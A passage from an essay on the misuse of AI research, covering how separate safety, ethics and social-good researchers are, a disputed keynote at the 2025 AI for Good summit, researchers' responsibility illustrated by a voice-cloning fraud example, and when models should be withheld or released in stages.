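| AI safety | Will the system do what people intend, and can they control it? | Does it stay reliable on unfamiliar input? | General machine-learning conferences |

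The translator could pass all four tests and still work perfectly for the border force. Individual researchers in every group ask about misuse, but none of the groups usually starts with that question.

It is unclear which group should deal with misuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, assign unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, but concede that a particular misuse can be hard to classify. They note that the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, counts malicious use as a safety problem. Computer security seems suited to studying misuse because it deals with people who have bad intentions, although *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out that security work sometimes concentrates on protecting a particular system and pays less attention to the harm that follows.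 For example, if a university group puts a translator online, a border force can misuse it without attacking any system.

The groups also have different backers. Shi and colleagues wrote that large companies were expanding their investment in AI for social good. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, attribute much of AI safety's direction to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and gives high priority to preventing human extinction. They trace AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. They also say that separate funding helps keep the two fields apart, though they do not measure this effect.

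### How separate are the groups?

Roytburg and Miller measured who works with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety, and that a language model judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both.

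They then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. These percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about 51 of every 100 links would have joined two people from the same field.

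That is a large difference, but the method exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller sorted people into fields by the keywords in their papers and used the same papers to link co-authors. Two people who write mostly with each other will therefore nearly always be assigned to the same field, and comparing the network with randomised ones does not remove this effect. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The percentages above don't allow for a middle group, so Roytburg and Miller must have either assigned these people to one field or left out their links.

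Their other results suggest a milder separation. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But that figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of the concentration exists because a few people have a great many co-authors.

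Co-authorship also doesn't capture all contact between the fields, since safety researchers may read and use ethics papers without writing one with an ethicist, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found that safety research covers many kinds of risk besides human extinction, so the two fields may overlap more in subject matter than in membership.

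Roytburg and Miller did not treat work on AI for social good as a group, so their study can't show how separate that work is from research on misuse. The closest evidence is LeFevre and colleagues' finding that most social-good work on language appears outside ACL. Researchers who publish elsewhere are unlikely to hear about misuse from the ethics discussions at ACL's conferences, although they may hear about it in other ways.

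### The case for specialists, and its limits

Misuse specialists know things that most AI-for-good researchers don't. Someone who builds a model to detect crop disease may not know how fraudsters find their victims, or what surveillance a country's law permits. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* notes that even safety and security often need different expertise and methods.

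But specialists in misuse mostly study techniques in general. Brundage and colleagues could warn about targeted propaganda, but nobody had the job of reading the paper on HEALER, the program that helps homeless shelters choose whom to inform about HIV, and asking how someone could use it to spread rumours. Yadav and colleagues knew what data HEALER needed and could decide whether to release them. Authors usually make such choices before any outsider sees the work. Whether they also have a moral duty to consider misuse is a separate question.

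The drug-design demonstration drew on the knowledge of both AI-for-good and misuse researchers. The company's researchers might never have tried it if they had not been invited to a weapons conference, and the conference organisers could hardly have done it alone.

Some problems also get little attention from anyone. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. By this count, misinformation, disinformation, spam or phishing came up in 53 of the universities' 3,578 papers (about 1.5%) and 8 of the companies' 1,527 (about 0.5%). Only 38% of the papers on these subjects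 counted as safety and reliability research.

Strauss and colleagues also found little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, even though researchers often move between them. University researchers study these harms more but have less data about them, because the companies can see how people use their models, while university researchers have to rely on public incidents and a few released chat logs.

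These counts probably understate the work on misuse. A paper about romance scams could easily contain none of the search words, and companies publish much of what they know in investigators' reports instead of research papers. They may also be right to keep some of it private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), an earlier review of 80 papers from three leading companies, gives the example of security techniques that an adversary could learn to evade if they were published. Even so, that review identified three areas of safety research with few or no papers where, in its assessment, companies were unlikely to gain much more reason to invest.

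Dubious uses are easy to miss. Strauss and colleagues complain that when companies do disclose risks, they write almost entirely about malicious users and ignore profitable uses that may do as much harm. The researchers mention lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Such harm can happen without anyone intending it, so it falls outside the 2018 report's definition of malicious use, and a survey of projects with a positive purpose would also leave it out.

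Dividing the literature this way is reasonable, since a reader can read a second survey. The division works much less well for a new method, because its authors may assume that misuse specialists will examine it, while those specialists never hear of it.

### Where the fields overlap

The survey by Shi and colleagues does cover some misuse. One of its eight domains is combating information manipulation, which includes misinformation and reputation fraud, such as fake reviews. In 2013 this domain had about as many papers as healthcare, which later pulled ahead. Researchers in this domain have to study how people deceive others with text and images. Those who work on public safety often use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, because they expect an opponent, such as a poacher, to respond to their actions. Their work weakens the argument that only outside specialists understand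 attackers, although planning against a poacher is different from asking what a poacher could do with your program.

Tools against manipulation can also help manipulators. Suppose researchers release a program that detects 90% of machine-written comments. A propagandist can write ten versions of a comment, run them all through the detector and post one that passes. If the detector's errors were independent, at least one version would pass 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the time. Versions of the same comment resemble one another, so the real figure is probably lower, but writing 100 versions takes little more effort than writing ten. Pix2pix's training relies on a similar principle, with one network learning to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

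Brundage and colleagues, for their part, strayed into social good when they suggested using AI for “public-good security”, by distributing defensive tools widely.

### The dispute at the 2025 AI for Good summit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, holds an AI for Good summit in Geneva. Abeba Birhane, a co-author of the study that traced computer-vision papers to surveillance patents, gave a keynote there in July 2025. She planned to criticise the idea of AI for social good and to name technology companies whose products, she said, were helping governments at war.

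In *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (Birhane, 2025), Birhane says she submitted an abstract more than a month before her keynote and the slides a week before. Two hours before the talk, the organisers told her to change the slides substantially or replace the keynote with an informal conversation without visuals. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and replaced “genocide” with “war crimes”. In an interview, *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), she says she also removed a slide accusing Meta of downloading data illegally.

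Birhane refused to drop a slide that read “No AI for War Crimes” and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She says the organisers asked her to remove it or add hundreds of other logos, then told her to withdraw, and changed their minds about ten minutes later. She gave the talk with the slide in it.

ITU said in a published statement that “all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints” on the role of technology in society. Coda Story, which printed the statement beside a version of Birhane's account, noted that ITU did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told Coda that nobody from ITU had contacted her or apologised.

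The details of the negotiation therefore come from Birhane alone. She has published both versions of the slides, which show what changed but not who asked for the changes. ITU had an obvious opportunity to contradict her. The transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) shows that much of her criticism stayed in the talk. On stage, Birhane accused Microsoft and Google by name of working with governments that enable war crimes. She asked the UN to end its partnerships with such companies and called for cloud computing to be regulated as a dual-use technology.

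ITU gave no reason for the requests in its statement. A UN agency might want to avoid accusing a member state of genocide from its own stage. The suggestion of adding hundreds of logos points to a different worry, about singling out particular companies, some of which had sent speakers. Of the 82 speakers on the main stage, Birhane counted 37 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. She calls industry's presence overwhelming. Industry had less than half of the speakers, but more than four times as many as universities and civil society organisations combined.

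If Birhane's account is right, the summit excluded material in a worse way than Shi and colleagues did. Shi and colleagues told readers what they had left out and where to find it, but the audience in Geneva could not have known about the missing slides until Birhane published them.

Birhane also asked the summit to stop judging its success by attendance and to make room for criticism. Three days later, ITU (2025) announced that the summit and a parallel UN event had drawn over 11,000 participants from 169 countries. ITU has since launched an AI for Good Global Commission to promote responsible use of AI. Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'* names the first co-chairs as Rwandan President Paul Kagame and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff.

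## Are researchers responsible for what others do with their work?

Researchers who publish a method usually do not know who will use it, unlike the technology companies that Birhane criticised in Geneva, which know who their customers are. Researchers disagree about how far they are responsible for the consequences.

Suppose a university group develops a voice-cloning program that lets patients who have lost their speech talk through a computer in their own voices. Many patients have only a few old voicemails, so the group designs the program to work with 20 seconds of speech. It publishes the paper, the code and the trained model. A volunteer adds the model to a free toolkit, and a small company uses the toolkit to run a website where anyone can upload a recording and make the voice say whatever they type. A scammer uploads 20 seconds of a student's holiday video, phones the student's grandmother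 in the student's voice, and gets her to send $9,000 by describing a car accident.

The researchers might deserve blame for the grandmother's loss, or they might have had a duty to make such frauds less likely. Someone can have a duty to help prevent a fraud without being to blame for it. For example, the grandmother's bank may have a duty to question unusual payments, although nobody would call it the culprit. And if the researchers took every reasonable precaution, they did their duty and deserve no blame, even though the fraud succeeded.

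### “I didn't make the gun”

On one view, methods are neutral and users are responsible for what they do with them. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists perceived neutrality among four common barriers to responsible work on AI. The argument is that a method can serve good and bad purposes, and harms nobody until someone chooses to do harm with it. Whoever freely makes that choice is responsible for the harm, so if a swindler uses a published method to commit fraud, the swindler is responsible rather than the researchers who published it.

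Widder and Nafus (2022) heard this argument when they interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. One engineer compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. The engineer saw no way to stop the harm, “because I didn't make the gun”.

The premises are plausible and imply that the swindler is to blame, but they leave open whether anyone else is too. If a hotel clerk gives a stranger the key to a guest's room without asking for a name, the thief is fully to blame for the theft, and the clerk has still done something wrong.

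The argument does show that people are not responsible for misuse merely because it was possible. Nobody blames a knife maker for a stabbing, and the respondent who told van Miltenburg that hammers have harmful uses too made a similar point. But a knife can hurt only people within reach, while one voice-cloning program can imitate thousands of grandchildren. It also enables a trick that most swindlers could not manage without it. The authors' program is therefore closer to the gun than the engineer's pipe machine was.

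Another of van Miltenburg's respondents said that people who don't want to use AI are not forced to. Van Miltenburg replies that nearly all the harms in the survey come from other people's use of the technology. The grandmother, for example, may never have used AI.

### What the authors could foresee

On a stricter view, people are responsible for a harm if they could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm and could have made it less likely without an unreasonable burden. Anyone who builds a program that copies a voice from 20 seconds of speech can foresee that somebody will use it to impersonate a victim's relative. The researchers who built it therefore share responsibility for the fraud unless they took reasonable precautions, even if they did not foresee the particular swindler.

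The hardest question to settle is how much a safeguard would burden staff and patients. An obvious safeguard is to have the owner of a voice read a random sentence aloud before the program copies the voice, but the patients can't speak. A speech therapist could confirm each patient's identity instead, but this would take staff time and exclude patients who have no therapist. If the researchers considered these options and decided against them, they may have been wrong, but they are less to blame than researchers who never thought about fraud.

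Some researchers doubt that they can foresee much. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities for *That's important, but*, and one called it “extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong” before people use a system. This is a reasonable excuse for not foreseeing indirect effects, such as how voice cloning will affect people's trust in phone calls over the next decade, but a weak one for not foreseeing fraud, which many people would think of first.

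Good intentions can make even obvious misuse easier to overlook. Several people whom Do and colleagues interviewed thought their work needed less scrutiny because they meant it to benefit society. One said that worrying about negative consequences made little sense for research designed to reduce an existing problem. Researchers who write a paper to help patients could easily think the same. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones, a bioethicist at the University of Montreal, argues that focusing on researchers' intentions misses how risks arise once others adapt the work.

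*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers list in their models' documentation, the risks that researchers describe, and the harms in a database of real incidents. Malicious use makes up over 22% of the recorded harms, 17% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of the developers'. The 22% may not be the true share, because the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, but that does not explain the gap between developers and researchers. Developers seem to overlook, or leave out, misuse that other people in the field can foresee.

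Foreseeability needs a limit, because anyone with enough imagination can think of a harmful use for almost anything. An outcome is fairly attributable to the authors only if their work made a real difference to it, they could have foreseen that kind of outcome, and they could have done something reasonable to prevent it. The grandmother's loss meets the first two conditions and perhaps the third. An arms manufacturer's use of the paper's noise filter in a missile ten years later would meet the first condition at most.

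### Someone else would have published it

DeepNude's developer said that someone else would soon have made such an app. The voice-cloning researchers could similarly argue that they aren't responsible for the fraud because another group would have published the method and the fraud would have happened anyway. But people can be responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. A getaway driver is still to blame even if the robbers had another driver ready.

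The argument is more useful for judging how much difference the authors made. Suppose another group would have released an equally good program six months later, and that such a program gives 50 patients a voice and enables ten frauds each month. By publishing first, the authors help 300 patients who would otherwise have had to wait, and they enable 60 additional frauds. After those six months, their having published makes little difference. If the authors say the later frauds would have happened without them, they also have to say the later patients would have been helped without them.

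Researchers who say they aren't responsible for what others do with their work seldom apply that argument to its benefits. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), published by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, points out that funders pay for AI research because of its expected impact. A group that wins a grant by promising to help patients can hardly claim that the consequences of its work are not its concern.

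Sometimes a paper adds nothing to what swindlers can already do. One language researcher told Do and colleagues that anyone producing fake news on a large scale “probably wouldn't even have used our model”. If better models are freely available, that is a good reason not to worry much. But many other interviewees said something similar about their own work, and none could say at what point research would need a closer look.

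Even where publication is inevitable, authors can choose how to publish. Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer who worked on a toolkit with models for face detection, which finds faces in a picture. The team removed parts that would have made it too easy to adapt these models for face recognition, which identifies the people. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it took more work. The voice-cloning authors could likewise make fraud harder, though they couldn't prevent it.

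### Responsibility spread over many hands

The grandmother lost $9,000 to a swindler, and everyone else involved has a truthful excuse. The researchers wrote a research prototype, and the volunteer only packaged it. The website company's terms forbid fraud. The phone company carries millions of calls, and the bank followed its customer's instructions.

Widder and Nafus found that engineers pass responsibility both to the people whose work they build on and to the people who use what they build. One engineer, who had built demonstrations of machine translation from existing open-source parts, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it. This engineer thought that the final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use, and assumed that the next specialist in line would know about bias. Another engineer, who led a team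 making virtual-reality software for the defence industry, was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, because this made it possible to “turn a blind eye to certain social aspects”.

Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. It saves programmers time by letting them use a part without knowing how it works. The engineers divided responsibility in the same way, and treated the effects of their work as somebody else's job. *No One to Blame* (2026) warns that sharing responsibility like this can dilute it until no single person or organisation is answerable.

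One reply is that everyone in the chain could have made the fraud less likely, and each had a duty to do so even though the others had it too. If the five parties other than the swindler each had a safeguard that stopped 30% of the frauds reaching it, and the safeguards worked independently, about 17% of frauds (0.7⁵) would succeed, compared with all of them if there were no safeguards.

The authors' own safeguard appears to be more useful when the other four do nothing than when they have safeguards too. If the other four do nothing, it prevents 30 frauds in every 100 attempts. If they have safeguards, about 24% of frauds get past them, and the authors' safeguard reduces this to 17%, preventing about seven in every 100 attempts.

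The duties need not be equal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could prevent. It covers businesses that use AI, which would keep the main responsibility, but its criteria also fit the voice-cloning case. The website company probably has the most responsibility, because it can see which recordings people upload, can close accounts and makes money from the service. The authors cannot see the uploads, but they knew before anyone else that 20 seconds of speech would be enough to clone a voice, and only they could decide whether to release the trained model.

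Regulators can also penalize one party in a long chain. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), the US Federal Communications Commission fined the phone company Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Joe Biden, regardless of who had made the voice.

Widder and Nafus ask engineers to start from what they can see and do from their own position, and from their relationships with those before and after them in the chain, rather than to foresee every possible use. They borrow this idea, called located accountability, from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. The volunteer could ask the authors how they tested the model, for example, and the company could ask the volunteer. Widder and Nafus suggest writing such expectations into contracts, or attaching a document to each model so that everyone who handles it can add the problems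 they find. For those who see modularity itself as the problem, they describe a more radical approach, which is to stop building general-purpose parts and work closely with one community. The voice-cloning group could do that with a single clinic, but patients elsewhere would then have to wait for somebody to do the same for them.

### Individuals or institutions?

Many researchers would assign most of the duty to prevent misuse to institutions such as universities, companies and governments. People can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, and individual researchers often lack the time, training and authority to prevent misuse. Institutions have more of all three.

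The interviews support the premise about individuals. A new faculty member told Do and colleagues that they felt some responsibility but also “so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it”. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that nobody had set aside any working time for such questions. Another engineer watched videos of garment workers whom a client wanted to track by computer and saw that they worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. Her team gave the project low priority until the client pulled out. Widder and Nafus suggest that such quiet resistance may have felt like the only option.

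Some researchers rely on safeguards that don't exist. Several researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed expected their institutional review board, the committee that approves studies on human subjects, to catch harmful consequences. US rules exclude the wider effects of research on society from the board's review. A board would check whether the voice-cloning patients had consented to being recorded, but not whether a scammer could use the program. Doctoral students relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

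Experts outside these research groups also hold large organisations most responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 who was responsible for dealing with 24 AI risks. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study defined responsibility by combining who can address a risk, who should, and whose inaction would let the harm happen. Powerful organisations are, almost by definition, able to address risks and likely to let harm happen if they don't act, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems about who has a moral duty. The study also covered AI risks in general, where the author of a single paper is a minor figure.

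The argument shows that institutions owe more, but it doesn't remove the authors' responsibility. Kaffee and colleagues say that responsibility stays with researchers and practitioners until there are structured efforts to prevent misuse. In the voice-cloning case, even a university with an excellent review office would need the authors to tell it what the program can do. The argument is most useful for deciding how much to blame each person. A doctoral student with a deadline, whom nobody asked to think about fraud, deserves less blame than the professor who ran the project.

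### What researchers say

Surveys suggest that researchers worry about misuse more often than they act to prevent it. In the survey that Kaffee and colleagues ran from April to June 2022, 77% of language researchers called dual use somewhat or very important to their work, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they took no steps, and another 22.7% said they chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse. Neither of these last two percentages gives a whole number of people out of the 48 who completed the survey, so they are probably based on fewer answers.

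Another 208 people began the survey and did not finish, mostly stopping after the questions about themselves. The 77% is 37 people. If nobody who dropped out considered dual use important, the share among all 256 would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 96%. Neither extreme is likely. People who care about misuse were probably more willing to finish a survey about it, so 77% is more likely to be too high than too low. If respondents did care more than most, it is more striking that so many of them did nothing. Nearly all respondents were based in Europe or North America, so the survey can't show what researchers elsewhere think.

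Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran a larger survey for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) in May and June of the same year. In it, 59% of respondents, including 74% of women and 53% of men, agreed that it was unethical to build and release a system that “can easily be used in harmful ways”. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the active researchers the survey was meant to represent. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL's members. The survey covered many controversies in the field, so it probably attracted fewer people with a special interest in misuse than Kaffee and colleagues' survey did.

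Kaffee and colleagues take the 59% as a sign that researchers are responsible for minimising misuse, but the survey question wasn't quite about that. Someone could think it wrong to release the voice-cloning model and still blame only the swindler for the fraud. Others may have disagreed because they weren't sure what "easily" meant, and Michael and colleagues admit that the wording was vague. In the same survey, only 41% thought that governments should regulate the development and use of language systems. Many researchers thus seem more willing to accept a moral limit on their work than a legal one, though respondents complained that the regulation question was vague too.

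Both surveys took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and opinions may have changed since. Van Miltenburg's October 2024 survey of text-generation researchers is more recent, but it can't show how many accept responsibility. Only 23 of the 400 to 500 people on the mailing list replied, and van Miltenburg didn't collect personal details or count how many gave each answer.

The survey report is more useful for van Miltenburg's own argument, which is about duty rather than blame. Research can do harm that nobody intended, and researchers may be able to avoid some of it, so they have a responsibility to learn how. They do not all have to make ethics the focus of their work. Van Miltenburg told respondents who saw no point in the survey that society pays academics to acquire and share knowledge, and that this privileged position obliges them to ask how their work affects other people.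 By this argument, the voice-cloning researchers should at least find out what others have learned about preventing voice fraud.

The interviews by Do and colleagues partly explain the gap between concern and action. All 20 researchers said considering unintended consequences was important, and 18 had seen such consequences from their own research. None looked for them systematically in advance. Ten said they did not spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none. Most considered them only when a grant application, review board or conference required it. One had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because “that is kind of why they were funding us”. Do and colleagues chose the 20 to cover different subjects and career stages, so these counts are not estimates for computer science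 as a whole.

Published papers show a similar gap, and this evidence does not depend on who answers a survey. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examines 54 papers on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks, where the potential for misuse is obvious. It finds that 57% of the papers acknowledge dual use, but only 15% report a specific countermeasure. Some researchers may have taken precautions, such as withholding their code, without reporting them. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) likewise finds that most papers on the security of language systems consider misuse only as an afterthought or not at all.

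More recent interviews suggest that people still find it hard to say who is responsible. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), participants, some of them developers, largely agreed that AI was already having significant effects on society but struggled to divide responsibility among the many people involved. One described today's systems as “bits on bits on bits on bits”.

### A division of tasks

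The Partnership on AI's 2021 white paper makes six practical recommendations, two each for researchers, for research leaders such as professors and managers, and for conferences and journals. The last column applies them to the voice-cloning paper.

| Who | Recommendation | In the voice-cloning case |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report the contribution and its purpose, the possible consequences, and the computing power used | Write that 20 seconds of speech is now enough, and that this helps impostors |
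| Researchers | Make it normal to discuss consequences | Hold a seminar and invite someone who investigates fraud |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early | Ask about fraud while the group can still change the design |
| Research leaders | Commend people who point out risks | Thank the student who raises the problem, even if it delays the paper |
| Conferences and journals | Have peer reviewers assess how well authors discuss consequences | Ask for more if the paper mentions only patients |
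| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate expert review for risky papers | Consider publishing the paper without the trained model |

Reporting the computing power used to train a model shows how hard the method is to copy. If one ordinary computer was enough, many swindlers could train their own, and withholding the trained model would achieve less.

The Partnership on AI wants to keep the two kinds of review separate. Peer reviewers would judge only whether authors had thought carefully about consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A mixed group of experts would decide whether the work was too risky to publish in full, and would not rely only on the risks the authors had listed. If the two reviews were combined, the authors who described the dangers most honestly would be the most likely to have their papers rejected, and others would learn to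 write less about risks.

The white paper also makes the effort proportional to the contribution. A paper reporting a small improvement could include a short statement and cite a fuller discussion elsewhere, while a breakthrough would need a detailed statement. This saves a lot of repetition, but it can go wrong. If earlier programs needed three minutes of clear speech, reducing that to 20 seconds might look like a modest technical gain, but it would let swindlers use ordinary holiday videos. The Partnership on AI recognises that a small advance can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and would leave such cases to the separate expert review. That works only if somebody notices the paper and refers it. The white paper also acknowledges that its proposal could lead authors to play down their contribution to avoid the extra work, give criminals ideas, and make everyone feel safer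 than they are.

The six recommendations do not mention the website company, the phone company or the bank. The Partnership on AI says that no single group can deal with the consequences of research alone, but it chose the three groups it addresses because they are closest to research and peer review. It leaves product safety and the role of funders largely to later work. The white paper therefore gives the voice-cloning researchers a reasonable list of things to do before publication, but says little about who should act once the website is running. It also came out before anyone had tried most of its recommendations together, and the Partnership on AI expected to revise them after seeing how much of a burden they were and how well they worked.

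## When should a method or model be withheld, delayed or restricted?

If the voice-cloning group published its paper without the trained model, some swindlers and some clinics would have to wait for a usable tool. Whether the delay is worth it depends on who could clone voices without the model and how well people can defend against fake voices. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology (attackers) and how much it helps people who want to stop them (defenders).

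### What attackers and defenders learn

A publication helps attackers only if they could not have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers, and only if they can apply it. Their ability to apply it depends on whether they follow research, how much money and further knowledge they need, and whether they can adapt defensive work for attacks, for example by using a published detector to learn what it misses.

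The people who gain most from published research are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the “Goldilocks zone”. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would like to commit voice fraud. Ten could invent a 20-second cloning program on their own, 40 more could rebuild it from the paper, 150 more would need the code as well, and 600 could only use a finished model. The other 200 could not manage even that. Publishing the paper alone would enable 40 more people to commit fraud, adding the code would raise that to 190, and adding the model would raise it to 790. An author who worries about fraud might therefore publish the paper and withhold the model.

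Authors often defend publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this argument aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", because if every group reasons this way, they all publish. Their rule is sensible when several groups are about to finish the same work, but it goes too far when an equally good model is already free to download. Withholding another one then protects nobody and deprives the clinics that could use it.

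Defenders may learn of a danger from a publication or get ideas for a remedy. The warning is useful if the weakness was one of many hidden ones, but adds little if the misuse is obvious, as voice fraud is. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will work on a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. There is hardly any remedy to find for nuclear weapons, so a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb without helping anyone build a better bunker.

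### Patching software and patching people

When AI researchers argued about releasing language models in 2019, they borrowed many of their arguments from computer security. In that field, people who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later, and this tends to make everyone safer. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers can't assume that disclosing their own work will also make people safer.

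| | Flaw in a program | Convincing fake voice |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because there is a constant supply of flaws to find | Some could rebuild a published method, but few could have invented it |
| Who can use it? | Almost anyone, if somebody publishes ready-made attack code | Almost anyone, if somebody publishes a finished model |
| Does a remedy exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Only partial ones, such as calling the person back |
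| Can the remedy spread? | Yes, often through automatic updates | Slowly, because people and companies have to change their habits |

In 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. A program that detects synthetic voices might help, but it would have to listen to people's calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers.

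Detectors can also help the people they are meant to stop. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that writes fake news, to help researchers learn to detect it. When the team removed the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them.

The same problem arises outside AI whenever a fix is expensive to deploy widely. In 2003, a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks with a system that has no master key. Locksmiths, who are more used to secrecy than computer-security researchers are, called the researcher irresponsible.

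Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does for software flaws. They base this on argument and a few examples, not measurement. They also leave out every benefit other than security. A voice-cloning model could increase fraud and still be worth releasing because it helps patients.

Their favourable view of software also needs updating. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that AI agents have sharply reduced the skill an attacker needs, and that this favours attackers in the short term. More people can now exploit a published flaw before users install the patch.

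### Openness and caution

The AI community has good reasons for its habit of sharing its work. Other researchers can check a model properly only if they can run it. Sharing also helps groups that could not afford to train a model themselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of multilingual models such as M-BERT, which people may be able to adapt to languages that have too few texts to train a model from scratch. Defenders may also need to study a dangerous model to learn how to stop it, which was Grover's purpose.

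*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) points out that the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI, supports both openness and restriction. Under one principle, AI research “should remain open and accessible to all”. Under another, it is prudent to restrict access when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. The two principles conflict less than they seem to, because the second covers only a small part of research.

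Whittlestone and Ovadya, who also presented their argument at an AI for Social Good workshop, suggest that most people who disagree about openness have different beliefs about how bad misuse would be compared with the harms of secrecy, whether restricting a release would prevent much misuse, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Someone who thinks GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was harmless might still want to restrict it to practise for a more dangerous model. That would have been reasonable in 2019, and such models exist in 2026.

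One harm of secrecy is that it gives a few rich laboratories and countries more control over AI. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established procedures for deciding what to publish would reduce this danger. They also note that researchers have never been completely open. Most leave out something that others would need to run their systems, often for practical or commercial reasons.

Hagendorff (2019) makes a stronger case for caution in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*. Forbidden knowledge is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. Hagendorff discusses only knowledge with dangerous consequences, and gives the example of software that tries to tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Hagendorff judges such work by how much harm it could do, how soon, how easily people could get the knowledge, how much skill they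 would need and whether anyone would notice.

Forbidden knowledge need not be completely secret. Hagendorff lists eight levels of availability: the bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of the program), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model, the source code and a ready-made product. The order is debatable, since a trained model often helps an unskilled person more than source code does. But the list gives authors many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The published warning about the drug-design demonstration, for example, left out the operational details.

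An idea alone can also be dangerous, because publishing it may give it to people who would misuse it but hadn't thought of it. Hagendorff assumes that such people will always exist and that ready-made tools will let more and more of them act. The second assumption has held up well. But Hagendorff admits that what counts as forbidden changes with time and culture, so somebody still has to decide what to forbid, and that person may have motives besides preventing misuse.

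A company can exaggerate a danger to justify keeping a valuable model to itself, which Crootof (2019) calls the pretext problem in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. Crootof's remedy is partial openness, in which the company keeps the model but describes what it does and explains why it is dangerous. Outsiders can then criticise reasons that “don't pass the laugh test”, but only if they know enough about the model to judge those reasons.

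Crootof also points out that a laboratory can delay releasing a model but can't take it back once released. This favours waiting when the harm is uncertain. Taken too far, this argument would stop all research, because harm is always somewhat uncertain. Crootof leaves open whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should decide.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that its participants still disagree about whether openness should be mandatory or conditional. Developers have tried several ways of restricting a release, and these can be judged by their results.

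### Staged release: GPT-2

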